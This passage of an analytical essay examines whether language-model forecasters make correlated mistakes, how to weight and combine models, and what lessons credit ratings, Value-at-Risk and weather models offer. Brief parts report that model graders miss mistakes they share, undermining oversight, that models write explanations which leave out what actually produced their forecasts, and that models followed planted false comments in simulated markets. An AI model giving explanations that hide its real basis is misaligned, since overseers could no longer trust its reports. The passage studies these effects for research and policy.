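If more capable models make more similar mistakes, joint failure could become more likely as forecasting improves. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often two models choose the same wrong answer, given their accuracy and origin. It implies the following rates for models from different companies that don't share an architecture (the basic design of the network):

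| Pair of models | 71 models, mostly 4 options | 349 models, mostly 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both of average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | 74% | 45% |
| Both one standard deviation less accurate | 52% | 39% |
| Added if they share a company | 2 points | 7 points |

Accuracy mattered much more than the company in the first group, but in the second, sharing a company or an architecture mattered about as much as accuracy. Using models from different suppliers may therefore help a little or quite a lot, depending on the models.

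More accurate models could agree more often when they err without being more alike in general, which would be less worrying. They answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors fall on the hardest ones. Those questions may have one especially tempting wrong answer, or the official answer may be wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It used a more refined measure, which Kim and colleagues describe as adjusting for accuracy and using the probabilities that models give to each answer. Adjusting for accuracy doesn't by itself account for tempting wrong answers, but the finding is harder to dismiss when two different measures support it.

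Shared mistakes also weaken one model's ability to check another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' exam answers, with each grader using its own answers as the key. The graders marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. Similarly, the supervisor in Bridgewater's forecasting system settles disagreements among ten copies of the base model, so when all ten make the same mistake, it has no disagreement to settle.

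In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 invented scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, as well as recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the team estimated how strongly it traded on that gap, then correlated the rest of its behaviour with that of the other models. Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests had higher correlations, while sharing a supplier made no significant difference.

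The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.001 or less suggest. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so one weak model that trades erratically produces six low correlations. The sample is therefore closer to seven observations than to 21. Weaker models may also be less consistent, and random variation in a model's trades lowers its correlation with every other model, so random variation alone could create the pattern.

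The correlated behaviour wasn't necessarily mistaken either, since two models that both buy when analysts are optimistic are correlated even when the analysts are right. Still, the correlation limits the benefit of combining models. The variance of this behaviour was 0.021 for a single model, and Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging many models could never reduce it below 0.010, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5.

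These studies mostly gave every model the same prompt, so institutions that write their own prompts may get slightly more varied forecasts than the measured correlations imply.

### From shared errors to shared decisions

Spiro also tested whether the Metaculus crowd had started to adopt the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes, and once Spiro adjusted for this, no clear influence of the models remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are unusually careful forecasters, so the result is weak evidence about people who accept a chatbot's first answer.

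The models may have learned their biases from people. Across five subject areas, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. Both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. If this pattern is typical, a human reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the model. But the correlation is based on only five data points, one of which represents just 16 questions, and it fell to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release.

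Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which language models traded directly. The true value of a single share started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the team replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model. When the models received accurate information about the value, they agreed and were right, so adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. With only models trading, the average gap between the two fell to between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

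In a second version, every model read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only models trading, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% to 68% of the models' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were mixed.

This experiment shows how much harm a shared false source could do, but it was an extreme test. The comments unanimously told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily models follow bad instructions. Each market contained copies of just one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models from different suppliers would have resisted the false comments better, or how human traders would have reacted. The team also ran each condition only three times.

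### Current models and live information

The newest benchmarks test much stronger systems, but they mainly measure accuracy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. The models could search the web through a system meant to block anything published after that date. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

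Perfectly calibrated forecasters could also produce this result, so it does not by itself show widespread joint failure. If eight models all gave a 75% chance to the same side of every question and were right 75% of the time, all eight would do worse than a constant 50% forecast on the remaining quarter of the questions. They would score about 57 on the benchmark's index, where a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The five best models in the test scored 57 to 58.

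Wang and colleagues examined records of how the models reached their forecasts and identified three recurring errors. Models trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The second error is the most likely to make models fail together, because every model that searches the web can find the same consensus.

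Differences in search results may also make forecasts differ. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction market questions, starting on 14 September 2026, and later gave these results to several models. All the models were less accurate than the market. For the same question and time, any two services returned mostly different web pages, and changing the service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. Forecasts from two companies that use the same base model with different search services might therefore differ more than forecasts from two that use different base models with the same search results. The scores alone can't confirm this, because two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

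When models did much worse than the market, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. It would be useful to know how often all four services missed the same information, because no choice of base model could make up for that.

Prediction markets seem to err on partly different questions than language models do. *TimeSeek* (2026) correlated the size of ten models' errors with the size of the market's errors and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41. These ignore the direction of the errors, so they aren't comparable with Spiro's 0.77. But they suggest that checking a forecast against a market price can reveal errors that another language model might miss, at least if the forecasting system hasn't already copied the price.

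Forecasting studies have established that models from different companies often give similar probabilities, and that averaging them can improve accuracy very little. Douven's result and the correction to Spiro's figures both indicate that models also share real mistakes when they answer without search. None of these studies measures how strongly the mistakes of current commercial systems are correlated when each uses its own search and harness.

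Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would give several companies' systems the same open questions and record a strong reference forecast at the same time. Measuring the rare cases when every system is badly wrong would take far more questions. If these failures occur on one question in a hundred, a set the size of Wang and colleagues' would contain about three.

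## When a less accurate but independent model is worth having

A model that is less accurate than the market leader but makes largely different mistakes can be worth having for some purposes and not others. A bank might improve its forecasts by combining the two models, but replacing the leader with the weaker model would make them worse. A supervisor might still want some banks to use the weaker model so that they don't all fail together, even though each bank would rather use the leader.

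### Adding a weaker model to a better one

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, studied how much weight to give each of two unbiased forecasts. Let the better model's errors have standard deviation s₁ and the weaker model's s₂, with correlation r between them. If the weaker model gets weight w and the better one gets the rest:

variance of the combined error = (1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

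Setting the slope of this expression with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (s₁² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless the forecasts always differ by the same amount. The weight is therefore positive only if the numerator is too, which requires r to be smaller than s₁/s₂. If the weaker model's errors are 1.3 times as large as the stronger model's, r must be below 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

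A plain average is harder to justify because it gives the weaker model half the weight regardless of its accuracy. If the weaker model's errors are typically 1.3 times as large as the better model's, the average beats the better model only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.50. If they are more than 1.73 times as large, the correlation must be negative. The table gives typical errors as multiples of the better model's.

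| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker model | Error with the best weights | Error of a plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 10% | just under 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | −49% | 0.96 | 1.12 |

The negative weight in the last row means the combined forecast should move away from the weaker model's prediction. At that correlation, the two models mostly make the same mistakes, and the weaker one exaggerates them. If the better model predicts a loss of $100 million and the weaker one $110 million, the formula gives about $95 million. Few managers would act on this, and a small error in the estimated correlation could make the adjustment harmful. When the correlation is above the threshold, a company should probably just use the better model.

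On yes-or-no questions, chance in the outcomes raises the correlation between two models' errors, but it also makes those errors more equal in size. Suppose two forecasters make independent mistakes with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13 on events that all have a true chance of 50%. Measured against the outcomes, their errors have a correlation of 0.95 and a size ratio of 0.99. Because the correlation is below the ratio, the weaker forecaster still gets 37% of the weight. An analyst who compared 0.95 with 0.77, the ratio of the original standard deviations, would wrongly reject a useful forecaster.

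### Why the best weights are hard to find

A company has to estimate the weights from past forecasts, and estimates from a short record can be far off. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the errors are normally distributed. The best weight for the weaker model is then 25%, which cuts the variance of the error by 9% compared with using the better model alone. With 20 past forecasts, the estimated weight is typically off by about 19 percentage points, which on average loses more than half of that gain. With ten, the company would do better ignoring the weaker model. With 100, it would lose only about a tenth of the gain, but a company that forecasts once a quarter needs 25 years to collect that many.

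Equal weights need no estimation, and they are right if the models are equally accurate. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, notes that many people considered the consensus forecasts Robert Eggert had published since 1976 among the most accurate forecasts of the economy. But estimated weights can do better. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two produced more accurate forecasts than a plain average of the same forecasting methods.

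Forecasters can reasonably start with equal weights for models of similar accuracy and change them only as evidence accumulates. If one model is clearly worse, starting with equal weights is a mistake unless its errors are quite independent of the others'.

### Tests with language models

The best-known argument for variety among language model forecasters comes from Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic. They asked which models a system should combine if it can make only five forecasts per question. They allowed at most three forecasts from any one model and scored all 101 possible combinations on 113 questions. The best combination had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

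On its own, Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models tested. But the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

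We would expect this if Grok 4's mistakes were the most independent, but the evidence is fragile. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they gave no confidence intervals. The scale is logarithmic, so a single question can matter a lot. Suppose Grok 4 gave an event an 80% chance, the team's other four forecasts were each 5%, and the event happened. Including Grok 4 would have raised the team's average forecast from 5% to 20%, adding 200 points on that question, or about 1.8 points averaged over all 113. One good forecast could therefore account for Grok 4's whole advantage.

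In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of whether two models combined could match or beat a third that was better than either. They arranged 70 models from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. For every pair of weaker models, they estimated the weights for combining their forecasts on half of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the other half.

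In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model. But the groups averaged about 70 pairs each, and a user would have needed to know in advance which pair to choose. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% succeeded with estimated weights and 6% with a plain average. Using more models hardly helped. Combinations of three succeeded in 12 groups, and combinations of four or five in 11.

Some details of the method could make pairing models look more or less useful than it is. Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to add up to 100%, so the weights could also lower every forecast and correct a tendency to overestimate "yes". That correction needs only one model, but they report that correcting the models individually doesn't generally explain the gains. They also split the questions at random, so related parts of one question could land in both halves, which would make the estimated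 weights look better than they were. However, the pairs had to beat whichever model did best on the test questions, which made the comparison harder for them.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reports a small improvement from choosing models for both accuracy and independence. The study tested 12 models on yes-or-no medical questions rather than forecasts. Its method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. With five models, this method was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% when models were added in order of accuracy. A rule that concentrated on avoiding similar answers did slightly worse than either, and its third choice ranked eleventh of the 12 in accuracy.

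The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding four more models gained less than one percentage point. Turkmen and colleagues explain this limit with the Gaussian copula, the function that rating agencies used for CDOs. For equally accurate models whose hidden scores all have correlation r, even the best combination of an unlimited number of them has this error rate:

lowest possible error rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(error rate of one model) / √r )

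The average correlation in the medical test was 0.55. At that correlation, if each model is wrong 20% of the time, the error limit is about 13%. If the models' errors were independent, choosing the most accurate models would provably always be best, so a less accurate but independent model is worth including only because most models' errors are correlated.

Large teams of models did worse in the same study. On general-knowledge questions, the method's error rate was 14.1% with six models and 17.1% with all 13. Thirteen models can answer yes or no in 8,192 different patterns, and there were only 8,000 questions for learning what each pattern meant.

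### When more models make things worse

A simple majority vote can do worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

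A vote among the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested was more accurate than 11 of them, even though it gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as Gemini. The average model was right only 75% of the time. Their conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore true for someone who already knows which model is best, but not for someone who would have to pick one without knowing.

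They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does little to support their suggestion that the group had knowledge that was lost in the vote. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time.

Adding less accurate models can make a combined forecast worse. In the summer 2026 FutureEval forecasting tournament, the ten best bots together almost matched the professional forecasters, but all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. Wilson reports that every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

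These results are consistent with the formula. The thirtieth bot is probably less accurate than the tenth and may use the same base model, so it may be neither accurate nor independent enough to improve the combined forecast. Grok 4 was nearly as accurate as the models it joined, and its forecasts differed from theirs. For an institution that wants better forecasts, a second model is worth paying for if it is slightly less accurate and fairly independent, but not if it is much less accurate and only a little different.

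### Ten institutions, one model or several

A less accurate but independent model can be worth having when the aim is to prevent joint failure. Suppose ten institutions share a model that fails badly in 5% of years, for all of them at once. If each instead used its own weaker model, which failed in 8% of years independently of the others, the average number of failures across the group would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 a year. But the chance of five or more institutions failing in the same year would fall from 5% to about 0.06%.

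Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures.

| How the harm arises | Shared model | Separate models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each failure costs $100 million | $50 million a year | $80 million a year |
| An emergency fund covers two failures, and each further one costs $100 million | $40 million a year | $4.7 million a year |
| Disaster follows only if five or more fail | 5% chance a year | 0.06% chance a year |
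| Disaster follows if even one fails | 5% chance a year | 57% chance a year |

The last row could describe ten border posts trying to keep out a crop disease. If one post lets it in, the other nine can no longer keep it out, so all ten should use the best model available. Banks are closer to the middle rows, because an economy can absorb one bankrupt bank much more easily than five. As a rough guide, separate models are better in this example if doubling the number of failures multiplies the harm by more than about 2.4.

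In practice, institutions would probably split among a few models. The next table assumes that the models fail independently, the leading one in 5% of years and each of the others in 8%.

| Institutions using each model | Average failures a year | Chance that five or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.53 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.65 | 12.6% | 0.4% |
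| 4, 3 and 3 | 0.68 | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| Ten separate weaker models | 0.80 | 0.06% | almost none |

A second model can increase the risk of a large failure. If five institutions use each of two models, the failure of either model takes down half the industry, so losing at least half becomes more than twice as likely. A supervisor who fears the collapse of the whole industry should still prefer two models to one. But if losing half the industry would already be a disaster, two models are worse than one and three are much better. The supervisor should then limit how many institutions use each model, so that the failure of one model can't cause a disaster.

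The table's figures also hold only if the models' failures are completely independent, which is optimistic. Suppose each of the ten weaker models fails in 8% of years, including 2% in which a common cause makes all ten fail at once. The chance of five or more failures is then about 2%, instead of 0.06%. Almost all of that risk comes from the common cause, so removing it would help more than improving any single model.

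### Why nobody pays an institution to be different

An institution that leaves the shared model takes on more risk itself but mainly protects others. In the example, the first one to leave raises its own risk of failure from 5% to 8%, while the chance that five or more fail stays at 5%. If others also left one at a time for separate models, that chance would not fall until the sixth institution left, when it would drop to about 2%.

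A bank that uses a different model may survive when its competitors fail, and can then buy their assets cheaply. If its own failure would cost it $100 million, the extra risk from the less accurate model costs it an average of $3 million a year. It would be the only survivor in 4.6% of years, so switching to the independent model is profitable on average if the bank earns more than about $65 million from surviving in such a year.

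Government rescues can reverse the incentive to use an independent model. Suppose a government covers the losses whenever five or more banks fail, but not when one bank fails alone. A bank that uses the shared model then loses nothing, because it never fails alone. A bank that leaves would fail alone in 7.6% of years, at an average cost of $7.6 million a year. The risk of being fired for being wrong alone gives economists a similar reason to stay close to the consensus.

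Private incentives can also lead to the wrong result when nothing unusual happens, as with the two hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Their theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either must be better on average than the second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The proof then works as follows:

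1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a firm's own evaluator, and the rival uses the algorithm. The firm should use its own evaluator, because if it hires second, a fresh opinion is better than the algorithm's second choice.
2. A nearly perfect algorithm would be better than the evaluator. So at some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either.
3. At that accuracy, a firm does as well when both use the algorithm as it would by using its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. It would do better still if the rival also used its own evaluator, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm.
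4. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does best to use it whatever its rival does. Both are still worse off than if neither had it.

The following invented numbers, which give the average value of the person a firm hires, have this pattern.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 10.0 | 10.5 |

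The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms choose it and each gets 10.1. If neither had used it, each would have got 10.5. Neither firm can reach that result by changing only its own choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a committee that has to hire two people. Under their first condition, the committee should hire its top choice, then rank the remaining candidates from scratch the next day instead of taking the second name on the original list. An organisation can therefore gain from independent judgement without buying another model.

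The closest equivalent in forecasting is probably investors looking for the same underpriced shares, since a fund that buys second pays a higher price. Towns ordering road salt don't compete like this unless salt runs short. For them, the reason to use different models is the harm done when all their forecasts fail at once.

### Rewarding models for what they add

One way to encourage independent models is to reward each model for how much it improves a combined forecast. In 2024, the epidemic modellers Kim, Ray and Reich proposed measuring this contribution. Dudley and Eisenberg want forecast hubs to publish it alongside each model's own accuracy.

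Suppose an outcome is 100, models A and B both predict 90, and model C predicts 115. The average is 98.3, an error of 1.7. Without C the error would be 10, and without A it would be 2.5. C is the least accurate of the three, but including it reduces the average's error by 8.3 points, compared with 0.8 for A. C may just have been lucky on this question, so a hub would need to average each model's contribution over many questions.

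These scores depend on who else takes part. If B's developer copied A and then withdrew, A's contribution would rise from 0.8 to 12.5, although A's forecast hadn't changed. A competitor can therefore sharply reduce an original model's reward by imitating it. A hub could limit this by grouping similar models and dividing the reward within each group. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest such groups for a different purpose, to stop a large family of similar models from dominating the average.

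They also propose that developers train models to avoid the ensemble's usual mistakes, or reward them for detecting turning points. Any model should still have to beat a simple baseline, because even random numbers are independent of other models' errors. Because the correlations between models' errors change, hubs would need to keep measuring them over recent periods.

Contribution scores have two weaknesses as a protection against joint failure. A model that helps only in a rare crisis adds little to average accuracy, so it would earn almost nothing in most years. Reporting results separately for different phases of an epidemic, as Dudley and Eisenberg suggest, would help if the record includes enough crises. The scores also need an organisation that combines the forecasts and pays for improvements, which ten banks that each buy a private forecast don't have.

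### Fallback rules and public alternatives

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well other remedies work in forecasting, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. The cheapest may be a fallback rule that limits the damage when the forecast is wrong. For example, a town could hold at least 1,500 tonnes of road salt whatever the model predicts. The Basel rules similarly set a floor under banks' own estimates of risk. If the salt rule costs $20,000 a year and a shortage would cost $1 million, preventing one shortage in 50 years would cover the cost.

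A fallback rule can also cover technical failures. For example, if a forecasting system loses access to search, its harness could return the last good forecast or no forecast.

But a fallback rule also relies on a forecast. If ten towns all hold 1,500 tonnes because no winter on record has needed more, they will all run short in a winter that needs 2,000. The rule should therefore allow for conditions worse than those on record, which makes it more expensive.

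Governments could also pay for alternative models, as they already do for weather forecasting. Suppose a joint failure of five or more institutions costs an extra $10 billion, on top of $100 million for each institution that fails. Moving from one shared model to three, with four, three and three users, cuts the annual chance of such a joint failure from 5% to 1.4%. This saves an average of about $360 million a year, while the weaker models' extra individual failures cost $18 million. Substantial public spending on two weaker models could therefore be worthwhile, even though no single customer would choose them.

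Independent models reduce correlated failures only if institutions use them. A government could require some institutions to do so, but those institutions would then have worse forecasts than their competitors and would reasonably ask for compensation. A milder policy is to publish the independent models' forecasts and require every institution to explain large differences between those forecasts and its own. This sacrifices less accuracy, but institutions that keep following the same leading model will still fail together when it is wrong.

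### Testing for shared dependence

A list of suppliers can hide shared dependence, so a supervisor could test for it directly by giving ten institutions the same open questions and changing one thing at a time. It could, for example, withdraw a search service, replace a base model or add a false news report to the evidence. If eight of ten banks raise their estimate of a default from 10% to 25% after seeing the same false report, they share a weakness even if their listed suppliers differ. As with banks' volatility estimates, the size of these changes matters more than whether the original forecasts agree.

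Such tests should also examine what decisions the banks would make based on the forecasts. If the eight banks would all sell the same bonds, the supervisor has found a danger and can ask some of them to hold more capital or sell more slowly, without making any of them use a worse model.

The tests could themselves make institutions more alike. If banks knew the questions in advance, they would adjust their systems to pass, and consultants would probably sell them all the same adjustments. A supervisor can reduce this risk by changing the questions each time and not publishing a model answer for banks to copy.

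## Which lessons from finance and weather apply to language models

Regulators already compare language models with earlier financial dangers. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). The comparison fits some properties of language models much better than others. The last column of the table below gives the likely effect on joint failure, compared with credit ratings before 2008.

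| Property | Credit ratings before 2008 | Value-at-Risk | Weather models | Language model forecasters | Joint failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders inspect the assumptions? | Largely | Largely | Yes for physics-based models | Hardly | More likely |
| How soon does the outcome test the forecast? | Years | A day | Days | Days to decades | Less likely on short-term questions |
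| Can acting on it change the outcome? | Yes, over years | Yes, within days | No | In some uses | Unclear |
| Do rules require its use? | Often | Often | No | Apparently not | Less likely |
| Who pays the supplier? | The seller of the security | The bank that uses it | Mostly governments | The user | Less likely |
| How often does the method change? | Every few years | Every few years | Every year or two | Every few months, sometimes without notice | Unclear |
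| Does wording change the answer? | No | No | No | Slightly | Slightly less likely |
| Does one model serve unrelated fields? | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly more likely |

### Assumptions that nobody can look up

Critics could find and dispute the correlation of 0.3 in the rating agencies' software, but a language model has no such setting for how often borrowers default together. Asking the model to explain its forecast may not help either. Xu and colleagues cite research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showing that these models had often largely determined a forecast before they wrote out any reasoning. An explanation can therefore sound sensible but leave out what produced the forecast.

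Tests that change one fact or source at a time can partly replace inspection. Wang and colleagues used such a test to expose a shared tendency among models. They asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate in July 2026, when the bank in fact raised it. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave another hold a 60–83% chance. With search, they found the committee's split vote and rising inflation, and none gave a hold more than a 30% chance.

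Visible assumptions helped little before 2008, because hardly anyone disputed the assumed value of 0.3. Even so, hidden assumptions probably make joint failure more likely, because critics have to guess which question will expose a fault.

### Quick checks, except for rare events

Language models have an advantage over credit ratings on short-term questions because their errors can be detected sooner. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a ranking of models that changes as questions resolve, and a small tournament for bots that runs every two weeks. If someone scores its forecasts, a model that keeps misjudging next month's inflation will be identified almost as quickly as an inaccurate weather model.

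A model's good forecasting record may not extend to a crisis. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested forecasts in simulated worlds where growth could suddenly turn into decline. For four quantities that often fell, including population and the number of cities, more capable models forecast worse (a correlation of −0.50 across 28 data points). This happened only where such a reversal was possible. The 28 points are not fully independent because the forecasts covered the same simulated worlds. But if the result holds in the real world, institutions that all choose the most capable model will have better forecasts in most years and worse ones in a crisis.

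The evidence from AI weather models is more encouraging, though researchers disagree about it. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes one study in which physics-based models predicted record heat, cold and wind better than AI models, and another in which AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) suggests that some AI models miss record temperatures because they are trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and this is milder than the extremes. AI models that instead gave probabilities for a range of temperatures were well calibrated for extreme heat and missed far fewer records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI models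 generally fail outside the range of past weather.

Institutions should ask language models for the probability of a bad outcome instead of a single best guess, as they should with economists. It isn't clear that these probabilities would be as good as the ones weather models give for heat, because weather models learn from decades of global weather maps and there have been far fewer financial crises to learn from.

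### Rules and payment

Before 2008, many laws and regulations required investors to rely on credit ratings. No rule seems to require institutions to use a language model's forecasts, so an institution that distrusts them can ignore them.

Regulators have also set few standards for testing these models. American bank regulators left generative AI out of the model risk guidance they revised in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, one of those regulators. The guidance covers how to validate a model and compare its results with outcomes, but it isn't enforceable even for the models it includes. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

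Institutions may converge on the same models without any rule requiring it, because they choose the most accurate ones. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 34 of 39 bot makers surveyed about an autumn 2025 tournament used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. These models came from several companies, so the bot makers' choices were less concentrated than they sound.

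Language model suppliers are also paid in a safer way than rating agencies were. The bank that created a CDO paid for its rating and wanted a high one, while a bank that buys a forecast for its own decisions wants it to be right. The old problem could return if a bank has to show the forecast to a regulator or investors, because it could try different prompts until it got a reassuring number. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that this could work, since fourteen frontier models in an experimental market reproduced the biases of human investors, and changing the prompt could change this behaviour. If consultants sold many banks the same reassuring prompt, they would all underestimate the same risk.

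### Evidence against the financial analogy

The most direct evidence against Barr's warning comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), in which two Federal Reserve economists repeated a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals. Traders buy or sell an asset that starts at 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can also see earlier trades. Traders herd when they ignore their own signal to follow the others.

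In the version of the experiment where traders could profit from herding, the professionals followed their own signals in 51% of decisions and herded in 6%. Four language models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions on average and never herded. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

The models' reasoning makes this less reassuring, because all four avoided herding by making the same mistake of ignoring the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. The models valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and at 30 after a bad one, so they would have sold on a bad signal. Given the earlier trades, the asset was actually worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so a trader should have bought either way. Following the crowd was the more profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, and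 they missed it every time.

The absence of herding also depended on how the test was set up. When Hansen and Lee guided the models toward profit-maximising decisions, they herded in 47% of decisions. In another test, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were reversed. With the colours reversed, they did the opposite of what the signals implied in a quarter of decisions. The models in the main experiment, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

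Hansen and Lee's result also depends on each trader having separate evidence. If ten banks' systems all read the same news, they can all reach the same wrong answer without copying one another. The experiment therefore weakens the comparison with economists who fear being wrong alone, but not the one with weather centres that share observations.

Evidence from simulated markets is also mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models usually kept prices closer to an asset's true value than human traders did, but their final results were also more alike. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that such markets may have been calm because they contained too little variety, and finds that different models behave very differently. Xu and colleagues note that no evaluation has established whether language models' published forecasts change real outcomes.

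For now, the danger of a feedback loop depends more on how institutions use the forecasts than on the models themselves. A rule that makes every bank sell when forecast risk rises would recreate the feedback loop seen with Value-at-Risk, however well the model reasons.

### New versions and silent changes

The rating agencies used the same correlation for years, while a supplier may replace a language model after only a few months. Frequent replacement limits how long a mistake lasts, but each new model can introduce another.

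Suppose every version of a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others. If one version lasts six years, its users have a 10% chance of relying on a flawed model for the whole period. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, users go through 18 versions in that time and have an 85% chance of getting at least one flawed version. The average time with a flawed model is about seven months in both cases. Fast replacement is therefore better when harm builds up slowly, as it did with bad mortgages, but not when a single wrong forecast can set off a wave of selling. It also helps little if the new version has the same flaw.

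Institutions may not know that a model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes how a supplier can alter the way it delivers a model, or replace the model, while keeping the same name. An earlier test then no longer applies, and institutions can't tell this from its results.

Researchers have found several such changes:

- *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on the same task, which was to predict an electrical property of materials. One model's typical error changed by nearly half an electronvolt in a day, after an update in November 2024.
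- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as a judge, shaped the preferences of other AI agents. The effect was large in May 2026 and zero in all eight repetitions in June, although the researchers had requested the same dated version.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) requested a fixed version at a low level of effort. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and in August it never did.

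None of these tests involved forecasts of future events, and researchers are more likely to report a dramatic change than a year in which little changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* also cites a study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions. The examples show that silent changes happen, but not how often they affect forecasts.

Newer versions aren't always better either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama models on 14 relationships between survey answers. The two older models got the direction right for 13 of the relationships and the newest for 10. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Bridgewater's comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3.

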